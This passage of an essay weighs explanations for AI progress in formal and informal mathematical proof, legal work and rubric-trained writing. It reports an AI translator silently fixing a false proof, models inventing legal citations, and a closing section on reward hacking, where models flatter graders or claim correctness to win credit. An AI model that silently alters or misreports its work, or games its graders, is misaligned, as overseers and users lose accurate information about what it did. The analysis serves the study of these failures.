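Mathematicians normally write informal proofs, which can be rigorous but use ordinary language and formulas and leave readers to fill in the obvious steps. A formal proof in Lean includes every step, and a small program called the kernel checks it. The verifiability explanation predicts that AI will do better at formal proof, while the data explanation predicts the opposite.

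Formal and informal proof differ greatly in the amount of data available. Lean's community library, Mathlib, has fewer than 2.6 million lines of code, according to a comparison from Columbia University's DAPLab (2026). The two kinds of proof differ just as much in the effort needed to check them. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. According to Anthropic's account of the theorem, several mathematicians had been checking it intensively for two months when one of them found a serious gap, and Wiles needed about a year to repair it.

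A Lean proof still needs some human judgment. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies four tests:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves exactly that statement, and not a subtly altered one.
4. Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

The first test needs experts to read the statement, which is usually short. Software does the rest, however long the proof is.

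### From AlphaProof to the Olympiad gold medals

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, found its proofs entirely in Lean. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes its two models. The formalizer translated problems from ordinary language into Lean. The solver chose each step based on the current goal and the facts it had already proved, and received a reward of 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the number of training problems as 80 million. When a problem was especially hard, AlphaProof also trained on variants of it before trying again. It solved three problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest one.

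AlphaProof got around the shortage of formal proofs because it needed only formal problems and could find the proofs itself. Even a mistranslated problem was useful practice, since Lean can check a proof of whatever the translation states. This supports the verifiability explanation, but the solver started as a language model trained on mathematics, Lean and code, so it didn't learn from the reward alone.

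Later formal systems made more use of ordinary language. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes Kimina-Prover, which alternates between informal reasoning and pieces of Lean code. The survey also notes a shortage of examples that pair an informal argument with its Lean version.

Formal and informal systems did about equally well on the 2025 Olympiad problems, although formal systems should have pulled ahead after 2024 if ease of checking mattered most. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. The company Harmonic also solved five, with proofs in Lean.

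Training a model to write informal proofs requires some way to reward good ones. A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, and many theorems have no final answer to check. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one solution in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). It trained a verifier, a model that looks for faults in written proofs, and added a check for faults the verifier had made up. The proof-writing model learned from the verifier's grades and learned to find and fix its own mistakes before submitting a proof. As the proofs became harder to grade, DeepSeek used more computing power for verification and trained the verifier further on the results, without human graders.

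A verifier of this kind is inexpensive to use but can be wrong, and its mistakes are harder to notice in research problems. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet published. OpenAI initially thought that six of its model's ten proofs were probably correct, but changed its mind about one of the six after mathematicians examined it.

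AI has since made informal proofs much faster to check, at least when they contain errors. In November 2026 Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in the proof (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Finding an error is easier than confirming that there are none, so this doesn't make informal checking as reliable as Lean.

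### Where the ideas of 2026 came from

The largest results of 2026 all have Lean proofs. This supports the verifiability explanation less than it seems to, because an AI may have found the ideas in ordinary mathematics and translated them into Lean afterwards, in which case the discovery didn't depend on Lean.

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero) that matter for the prime numbers lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that its model Claude raised the known minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. A staff member who isn't a mathematician had told Claude to try to prove the whole hypothesis. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. About 60 copies of the model then worked for a day and a half, testing ideas numerically against known zeros and reviewing one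 another's arguments.

Claude found the new bound by combining results from earlier papers, then wrote it up as a paper. While two mathematicians studied the paper, Claude and another staff member produced a formal version of the proof in Lean. The numerical tests were a different kind of check, because a calculation can rule out a bad guess in seconds but can't prove a good one.

Claude translated the three-decade-old proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean between August 7 and 17, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Dozens of agents followed a simplified published version of Wiles's argument and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had already done. They succeeded once they used Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which. Kevin Buzzard,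 who has a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. But the result does show how quickly AI can now turn an informal proof into a formal one.

**The equations of fluid flow.** The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smoothly moving fluid can develop infinite speeds, or "blow up". OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the clearest timeline for any of these results. About 100 agents first solved a related problem for a fluid without viscosity, governed by the Euler equations. OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, whose number grew to about 10,000. They reached a proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check the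 Lean version.

Human mathematicians had already done some of the work in this field. In September, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a blowup proof for the Euler equations with a smooth external force. They had worked on it for almost a year with heavy use of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, according to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) traces their strategy to earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which builds a solution by adding ever finer ripples that the existing flow amplifies.

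In November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says the proof follows one of the routes that experts expected. It starts with an approximate numerical solution, then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. The proof also has a Lean version, but the strategy didn't originate in Lean, since experts had already discussed it.

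For the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous result, it is less clear whether the informal argument came before the formal proof. Alpöge and Claude released their proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. In his note, Alpöge says he began with two ideas for a simpler problem with a similar structure, then guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem, where "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He adds that they "also formalized the arguments", which suggests that the arguments came first. But he doesn't say whether Claude worked out each later step before writing it in Lean.

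Lean may have mattered more to this discovery than to the others. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the work ran from October 6 to November 16 and that an unpublished prose draft passed 250,000 pages. Nobody could have read and checked that many pages in six weeks. Anthropic has said that it often formalizes Claude's new results while Claude is still proving them, and that Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it uses numerical simulations. If that also happened here, the starting idea was informal, but Lean helped determine which later steps were kept.

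Lean certainly helped after the discovery. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, some 220 times shorter than the original. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that it proves the same five theorems and passed every check. Nobody could yet explain the original proof from beginning to end, but an AI could still shorten it safely because Lean rejects any cut that breaks the argument. Producing a readable version is slower. Rubinstein's guide, which he wrote with three AI models, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

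AlphaProof is therefore the only system here that clearly found its ideas while working in Lean, and it did so on competition problems. In the research results where the order of informal and formal work is known, the main idea came from informal mathematics.

### Automatic formalization

Automatic formalization uses AI to translate informal mathematics into a formal language such as Lean. It weakens the contrast between formal and informal proof, because an informal argument becomes much easier to check once an AI can translate it.

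*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two formalization tasks. In the easier one, the AI is given a correct Lean statement of the theorem and has to turn an informal proof into any Lean proof that the kernel accepts. The harder task is to translate every definition, statement and argument faithfully. Success at the easier task shows that the theorem is true, but not that the informal proof was right.

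One of their examples concerns the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorization

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

This can't be right, since it gives −1 at x = 0, where p is 1. The correct factorization is

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1)

and both of its factors are nonnegative in the stated range. Asked to translate the false proof, the model quietly corrected the factorization and produced a valid Lean proof. Anyone who looked only at the Lean verdict would have concluded that the original argument was fine.

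Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and reaches its bound by a different calculation. They don't say the paper is wrong, and the Lean proof establishes the theorem either way. But the 17 hours of formalization evidently included some new mathematics, so "found informally, then formalized" is not quite accurate even for this result, which has the clearest timeline.

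The paper also proves that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result covers the worst case, where the text can be ambiguous in arbitrarily complicated ways, so we can't use it to estimate how often an AI would mistranslate an ordinary research paper.

Automatic formalization is a noisy check for training because the translator can fix errors in a proof without reporting them. Suppose a developer rewards an informal proof whenever a translator can turn it into valid Lean. The developer will reward a false proof if the translator repairs it, and won't reward a correct proof that the translator fails to translate. Also checking that the Lean proof matches the informal one could reduce both errors, but that is the harder task.

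Formal proof is also limited by the time and computation it takes. Wei's version of the verifiability explanation requires a check that takes seconds. Formalizing the Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours, and formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and about six billion output tokens (the word fragments a model produces). Even after the Riemann proof had shrunk to 76,000 lines, the strictest comparison that Rubinstein ran took five hours. This is much faster than human refereeing, but too slow for a check that a developer wants to run millions of times. Short proofs avoid this problem, and AlphaProof shows that training on them works.

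### How the explanations fare

The verifiability explanation predicted that formal proof would move ahead of informal proof, but the record on mathematical discovery doesn't support that. A defender can fairly answer, especially about the zeta function, that the informal work had its own checks, such as answer keys, numerical tests and trained verifiers. But in nearly any area of mathematics, someone can find some kind of check afterwards. To make a forecast, the defender has to say beforehand which kinds of informal work lack a good enough check.

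The explanation accounts better for trust and scale. Mathematicians accepted a 17-million-line proof within days because software could check it, and no informal proof of that length could have won acceptance. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), concludes from this that the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". The proof is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because number theory is also one of the best-documented subjects.

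That documentation is the best evidence for the data explanation. Claude's result on the zeta function combined published papers, and its Fermat proof followed a published exposition. But the data explanation has trouble accounting for how well AI writes Lean. Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, building on a library of under 2.6 million. Transfer from programming and informal mathematics probably accounts for much of this, but if so, the shortage of formal examples was not the obstacle that the data explanation assumed.

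The shortage of formal data is also ending. The Fermat and Riemann proofs together contain about 30 million lines, more than ten times as many as Mathlib. The shortened Riemann proof shows that they don't contain ten times as much mathematics, so line count is a poor way for forecasters to measure formal data.

The tacit-knowledge explanation fares worst. It forecast slow progress on informal proof because published proofs skip steps that an AI would have to supply. Formalizing a published proof directly tests whether an AI can supply them, and Claude did so for Fermat's Last Theorem with only occasional high-level instructions from a person. The explanation could still apply to judgment about direction and to clear writing. Alpöge chose the toy setting from which the Riemann proof grew, although the person who prompted the zeta function result mostly just told Claude to keep going. On writing,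 Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid describing another of Alpöge's results, a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude, as "so poorly written that it will take a while to check".

Developers' effort could account for progress on both kinds of proof. OpenAI put the cost of the Navier–Stokes result in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison estimates that work on all the problems OpenAI tried in that effort would cost $15 million at public prices. But the commercial-effort explanation predicts fast progress on both formal and informal proof, so comparing the two doesn't support it. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because early success attracted some of the spending. OpenAI moved its agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result made that problem look promising.

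Other results cost far less. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that OpenAI spent under $2,000 on each of ten problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade, though the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. These figures exclude the cost of training the model, which is where money should matter most if the commercial-effort explanation is right. A better way to test Lean's contribution would be to give one model the same unsolved problems with and without Lean, with equal computing for both, and have experts judge the proofs.

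## Legal judgment

The data explanation predicts fast progress on legal judgment, because courts, legislatures and lawyers have produced vast numbers of decisions, statutes and briefs. The verifiability explanation predicts slow progress, because no test can show which of two competent lawyers is right about a disputed statute. A court can end the dispute, but another judge might have ruled the other way.

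Other parts of legal work are much easier to check. From easiest to hardest, they run roughly as follows:

1. Whether a cited case exists. Anyone with a legal database can look it up in seconds.
2. Whether the case supports what a lawyer says about it. Someone has to read the decision.
3. Whether a contract meets a list of requirements. A reviewer can tick off each item, though the list may leave something out.
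4. How a court will decide. The answer arrives, but often months or years later.
5. Which side has the better argument when competent lawyers disagree. The only check is to ask more lawyers.

AI's performance should fall steeply from the top of this list to the bottom if verifiability matters most, but only slightly if data matters most, because the written record covers all five items. Predicting a court's decision is an awkward case because a developer can train a model on old cases and check its answers immediately.

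### Invented citations

Citations are the easiest part of legal work to check, yet language models became notorious for inventing them. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues in which models hallucinated (made up information) between 58% and 88% of the time on legal questions.

Courts are still finding these errors. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a count of confirmed or suspected false citations in UK cases. One update, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026), added seven. In August 2026 a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one attorney's filings, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and got every citation right. They also lag behind the technology. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For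 AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware judge's recent sanctions over a brief from the previous year.

The best current figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. Harvey, a company that builds AI for lawyers, supplied 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, checks each finished document against the task's source files and counts material hallucinations, meaning false statements that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. This count measures the same tendency as a rate of invented citations, though the two aren't quite equivalent. Among the fifteen highest-ranked entries in early December 2026, OpenAI's eight had between 0.03 and 0.09 material hallucinations per task, and the seven from other developers had between 0.36 and 1.68.

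A gap that large suggests that developers can nearly eliminate the problem, and that some have tried harder than others or used better methods. Reducing the problem this far doesn't seem to require a special legal database. On some settings, the general model GPT-6.2 Astra did as well as Astra for Law, OpenAI's legal product, which has its own search index.

Rewards may explain part of the difference. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 satisfied 96.0% of the lawyers' criteria, more than any other entry in the top fifteen, but also had the most hallucinations. A developer could get this result by rewarding a model for covering every required point without penalizing invention. Even Artificial Analysis added the hallucination penalty only in the latest version of its test. So the persistence of invented citations doesn't refute the verifiability explanation, but it shows that an easy check won't improve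 a model until developers build it into training.

Lawyers also fail to check. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose filing cited real cases but included quotations that didn't exist. When he learned this, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place, even though he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. As invented cases become rarer, a larger share of the remaining errors will probably be like this one, which a database search can't catch.

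### Research and document work

In early 2025, lawyers were still ahead of AI on some routine work. Vals AI, which tests AI on professional tasks, compared several legal AI products with practicing lawyers. According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, Harvey's product beat the lawyers at summarizing documents and answering questions about them. The lawyers did better at editing contracts and at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. The AI tools did better in easy cases than in complex ones.

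A second Vals AI study, run in July 2025, covered legal research. Vals AI's *Industry Reports* describes 200 questions about US law that the company put to three legal products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. All four AI products scored within four points of one another and above the lawyers, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The lawyers did better on complex questions involving several jurisdictions. The leading legal research companies didn't take part, so the near tie is weak evidence on whether their private databases help.

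The newest models score much higher on some legal tests than on others. Claude Fable 5 had the top accuracy in October 2026, 88.6%, on Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a collection of legal reasoning questions. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* requires a model to search case law and the web and then write a supported answer. Gemini 4 Carbon led that test in November with 55.8%. Scores are lowest of the three on Harvey's tasks, which require finished legal documents. The best was 27.1% on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* and 20.8% on Artificial Analysis's stricter version.

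The scoring could account for most of the drop from 89% to 21%, although the verifiability explanation also predicts a steep fall. On all the tests except LegalBench, a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion in the rubric. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria in Harvey's tasks but passed only 27.1% of the tasks. If the criteria were independent, a model with that success rate would pass about 27% of tasks with 35 criteria (0.963³⁵ ≈ 0.27). The same compounding makes long tasks hard, and it would lower the pass rate even if every criterion were easy to check.

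Comparing questions within one test avoids some of this problem. In Legal Research Bench, some questions require the model to reconcile authorities, for example by resolving conflicting precedents or comparing jurisdictions. The models together passed 20.7% of these, against 28.4% of all questions, and every model did worse on them than on the rest. That fits the verifiability explanation, but the gap isn't large. Rubrics in this test average about nine required items. If reconciliation questions had twelve, each no harder than usual, the pass rate would fall by roughly the same amount.

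The gap also seems to shrink as models improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, passed 21% of all questions and 12% of the reconciliation questions. The stronger Claude Opus 4.8 passed 44% and 40%. In log-odds, the gap fell from about 0.65 to 0.15. Claude Sonnet 5 fits this pattern less well, at 42% and 31%. Vals AI also gives the breakdown for only 14 models, none of them a current leader. Still, if verifiability were limiting performance on the harder questions, we would expect the gap to persist or widen.

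Overall progress on the test has been fast. Google's score rose from 21% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 56% with Gemini 4 Carbon about nine months later, a gain of 1.6 in log-odds. Scoring that requires every item to be right exaggerates the change, but the gain on a single item would still be around 1.0 if items were independent. In Mertens and colleagues' survey of workers, where legal tasks had a low success rate, the typical gain was 0.35 in log-odds a year. The fast progress favors the data explanation over the verifiability explanation, but a large reservation is that practicing lawyers wrote an agreed answer for every question in the test.

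People also benefit from using AI for this kind of work. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Schwarcz and colleagues in which upper-level law students used either a reasoning model or a model that could retrieve legal sources. Productivity gains ranged from about 30% to over 100% on tasks such as drafting and analyzing letters and complaints. But the students could catch the model's mistakes, so the result doesn't show how good the model's own judgment was.

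### Predicting courts

Older models could already predict some court decisions. In a 2023 study of cases about fiduciary duty (the obligation to act in another person's interest), GPT-3.5 predicted 78% of outcomes, according to Posner and Saran's review. GPT-3 predicted 73%, and a smaller model called Curie predicted 27%. Another study found that language models predicted Brazilian federal appeals better than human experts.

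These results may overstate the models' skill, because a model may have seen the published decisions during training. Published cases are also unrepresentative, since most disputes end without an opinion. A cleaner test would have models predict the rulings in pending cases. Even then, a model could predict rulings well by learning which judges favor which parties, without being good at working out what the law requires.

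### Models compared with judges

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied the precedent, which supported either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the defendant, who either regretted the conflict or ridiculed the tribunal. The judges tended to favor the sympathetic defendant and give the precedent less weight. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had in the same experiment. It still did so when prompted to decide like a federal judge.

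Their second experiment used an ordinary car accident. A passenger had suffered $750,000 in damages for pain, disfigurement and similar harms, and the judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska didn't. In half the versions the judge sat in Wyoming, which had a firm rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half the judge sat in South Dakota, whose looser standard called for the law of whichever state was most closely connected to the dispute. The researchers took that to mean the state where both people lived.

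GPT-5 decided each of the eight versions 25 times and reached the designers' answer in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges in the original study reached it 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 50%. GPT-4.1 was right every time under the South Dakota standard and wrong every time under the Wyoming rule, apparently because it always chose the state where both people lived. Testing only the South Dakota half would have given it a perfect score and made this fixed habit look like legal judgment.

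The judges probably weren't deciding at random. Only 31% of them applied the cap, although 46% should have by the designers' reading, and they avoided it more often under the standard than under the rule. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation. They also doubt that avoiding the cap was always an error. Under the South Dakota standard, judges must consider several factors, including where the injury happened, and the shared home state is only "likely" to be the right one.

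The Wyoming versions therefore test whether a model can apply a definite rule, and GPT-5 clearly can. The South Dakota versions come closer to contested judgment, but their score measures agreement with the people who designed the experiment. A model that gives the same answer 25 times is at least consistent, which older models often weren't. In another study that Posner and Saran cite, some models changed their answers when given the same legal dispute again, on up to half of the questions. But consistency can't show that an answer is right when reasonable judges would disagree.

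### Expert agreement as a check

A defender of the data explanation might say that law doesn't need an answer key, because a developer can have lawyers grade a legal answer and use their agreement as the check if enough of them agree. Someone who favors the verifiability explanation could make the same point to explain why AI has improved at legal research.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how well this works. Legal and financial professionals wrote realistic questions, 500 of them legal, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 weighted criteria. The best model scored 0.50 out of 1 on the legal questions and 0.37 on the harder half. The second score is low partly because the researchers chose the harder half by looking for questions on which models scored badly.

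When a second expert reviewed the rubrics, the experts agreed on 93.9% of the criteria. They agreed less about whether a particular answer met them. On 101 of the legal and financial tasks, two experts had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.589. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both experts passed about half of the criteria, chance agreement would be 50% and this kappa would correspond to about 79% observed agreement. They would disagree on three or four of the 17 criteria in a typical legal rubric. AI graders matched the experts about as well as the experts matched each other, with a kappa of 0.605 for GPT-4.1. So a developer can use AI to grade answers cheaply at roughly the quality of one expert, and can train on those grades despite the noise.

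Averaging many graders would remove much of the noise, but it can't settle a real disagreement. In one South Dakota version of the car accident experiment, with a sympathetic plaintiff and two people who lived in Kansas, only 18% of the judges chose the answer that the designers counted as correct. Only a few judges saw each version, so the exact percentage means little. Still, a model trained on the judges' majority answer would learn to avoid the cap, while one trained on the designers' answer would learn to apply it, and either could get a perfect score on its own answer key.

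A high score against expert agreement therefore measures how well a model reproduces what those experts accept. This is useful for most legal work, where clients want to know what other lawyers and courts will think. The score isn't evidence about cases where experts disagree, because rubric writers tend to remove those cases. Akyürek and colleagues, for example, told their experts to write criteria that most readers would apply in the same way. Rubrics are also a poor test of the tacit-knowledge explanation, since they contain only what lawyers managed to write down.

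Models have improved quickly on recorded legal material, including fairly complex questions. But nearly all of the evidence comes from questions with an agreed answer, so the biggest difference between the two explanations is almost untested. To test questions without an agreed answer, researchers could ask a panel of lawyers to answer each question independently, keep the questions they disagree on, and have other lawyers judge the reasoning without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it.

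### The legal market

AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models better at law. Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder* reports that OpenAI has set up a legal business under a co-founder of the contract software company Ironclad, and that Anthropic has formed partnerships with legal technology providers. OpenAI released Astra for Law in September 2026, according to Riley's (2026) *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*.

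Comparing that product with the general model gives a rough idea of what the extra effort achieved. At their highest settings, Astra for Law 6.2 passed 20.8% of Harvey's tasks in Artificial Analysis's test, and the general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 15.0%. The difference is about seven tasks out of 120, so some of it may be chance. Astra for Law also comes with a legal search index, so any real improvement could be due to better access to data.

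Commercial interest doesn't predict the hallucination results very well either. Anthropic has pursued the legal market too, yet Claude Fable 5.2 had 0.75 material hallucinations per task at its highest setting, about 25 times as many as Astra for Law.

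## Writing trained against rubrics

The verifiability explanation predicts fast progress on writing if a rubric is a good enough check, and slow progress otherwise. The tacit-knowledge explanation predicts that a model trained against a rubric will get better grades, but that expert readers will not like its writing much more. The data explanation predicts that AI would have written well from the start, because published writing is so plentiful.

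### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the usual method. A person or a model writes a rubric for each prompt and gives each criterion a weight, and another model, the grader, decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues used 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a common mistake 0.9.

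Suppose the task is to write the opening of a story about a lighthouse keeper, and the model produces these two attempts:

| Criterion | Weight | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows what the keeper wants | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Includes two sounds or smells | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Has a title | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids clichés | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 |

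Training compares attempts at the same prompt. If two more openings avoid clichés but meet no other criterion, they get 0.31 each and the average of the four is 0.48. A and B are equally far above that average, so training pushes the model toward both by the same amount, even though an editor might think only A was worth continuing.

The grader can also read the whole rubric and give the answer a single score. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way.

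### What rubric training has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model for medicine and science, using about 20,000 prompts in each field. They tested the medical version on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a grader's 1-to-10 rating alone. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. The GPQA gain is smaller but better evidence of real improvement, because that test has an answer key.

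In another HealthBench comparison, a model trained to imitate expert answers scored 20.4%, while one trained on human-written rubrics scored 34.8%. This is weak evidence against the data explanation, because a test scored by rubric favors a model trained on rubrics.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes the same comparison for writing. It reports scores on two writing benchmarks for small models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model):

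| Benchmark and model size | Before training | Imitating example answers | Rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench, 4 billion | 49.2 | 63.9 | 64.6 |
| WritingBench, 8 billion | 53.9 | 68.2 | 68.1 |
| Creative-v3, 4 billion | 27.9 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| Creative-v3, 8 billion | 36.0 | 43.8 | 38.9 |

Rubric training clearly raised the scores, as the verifiability explanation predicts if a rubric counts as a check. But imitation did about as well in three of the four cases and better in the other, and it used no grader during training. That favors the data explanation, although whoever assembled the examples may have used rubrics to select them. Models did all the grading, so these scores can't test the tacit-knowledge forecast about expert readers.

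Large developers also use rubrics. The Chinese company Moonshot trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 partly by having it compare pairs of its own answers against rubrics. Two of the rules forbade the model to open with praise for the user or to explain why its answer was good, since either can win over a grader without improving the answer. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes extending this approach from chat to coding, search and other agent work, with aesthetic quality among the criteria. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics so that the model couldn't adapt to just one. Because Moonshot also changed much else about these models, we can't tell from the quality of their prose how much the rubrics contributed.

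### Blind comparisons with human writers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), graduates of leading US writing programs wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

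The experts judged the AI passage better written about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of one author at a time, the figures rose to 58% and 70%. The study reports these results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic. They were 0.13 and 1.82 before fine-tuning, and 1.87 and 5.42 after. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. For the experts after fine-tuning, (0.58/0.42)² is about 1.9.

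*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal with 28 expert and 131 lay judges. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases when the AI had only a prompt, but preferred the AI passage in 62% after fine-tuning. In interviews, the expert writers described losing confidence in their own taste.

Fine-tuning on an author's books trains a model by imitation, without a rubric or grader, so the experts' change of mind supports the data explanation over the verifiability explanation. It also counts against the tacit-knowledge explanation, at least for short passages, because the model evidently learned enough of whatever the authors couldn't have explained about their style by training on their books.

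But the data explanation's simplest forecast failed, because the models of 2024 had already trained on a great many books and still lost badly with expert readers. The size of an author's body of work also made almost no difference to how often readers preferred the AI. How closely the examples match the task seems to matter more than how many there are. Fine-tuning removed much of what made the prose recognizable as AI writing. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The recognizable style may come from training on the preferences of people and graders, but the experiment wasn't designed to show this.

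These passages were short, and the instructions specified their content in detail. The human writers were also imitating someone else, which professional novelists seldom do. The result therefore doesn't extend to planning a novel or finding a new voice.

General readers liked AI prose even without fine-tuning, so the data explanation's forecast roughly held for them. But their individual judgments are a very noisy check on that forecast. In the prompted comparisons, Cohen's kappa for writing quality was 0.08 among general readers and 0.41 among experts. Even these experts agreed with each other less than the experts who applied legal and financial rubrics did.

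Newer results on poetry fit this pattern. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), participants who weren't told the source of ten poems rated the AI ones 5.30 out of 7 and the human ones 4.18. They identified the source correctly only 47.3% of the time and tended to think the poems they liked best were human. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), readers of Japanese haiku were also close to chance at recognizing the work of several models. A forecast about AI writing has to specify whose judgment will count, because general readers and experts can judge the same models' writing in opposite ways.

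### Higher grades for worse answers

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as a sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in a grader's scores tends to average out over many attempts, but bias doesn't. If a grader gives long answers higher scores, training will make answers longer whether or not they improve. Researchers call this reward hacking. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a crude form of it, in which models earned credit by claiming that their answers were correct. The remedy was to make the grader quote supporting text before giving credit.

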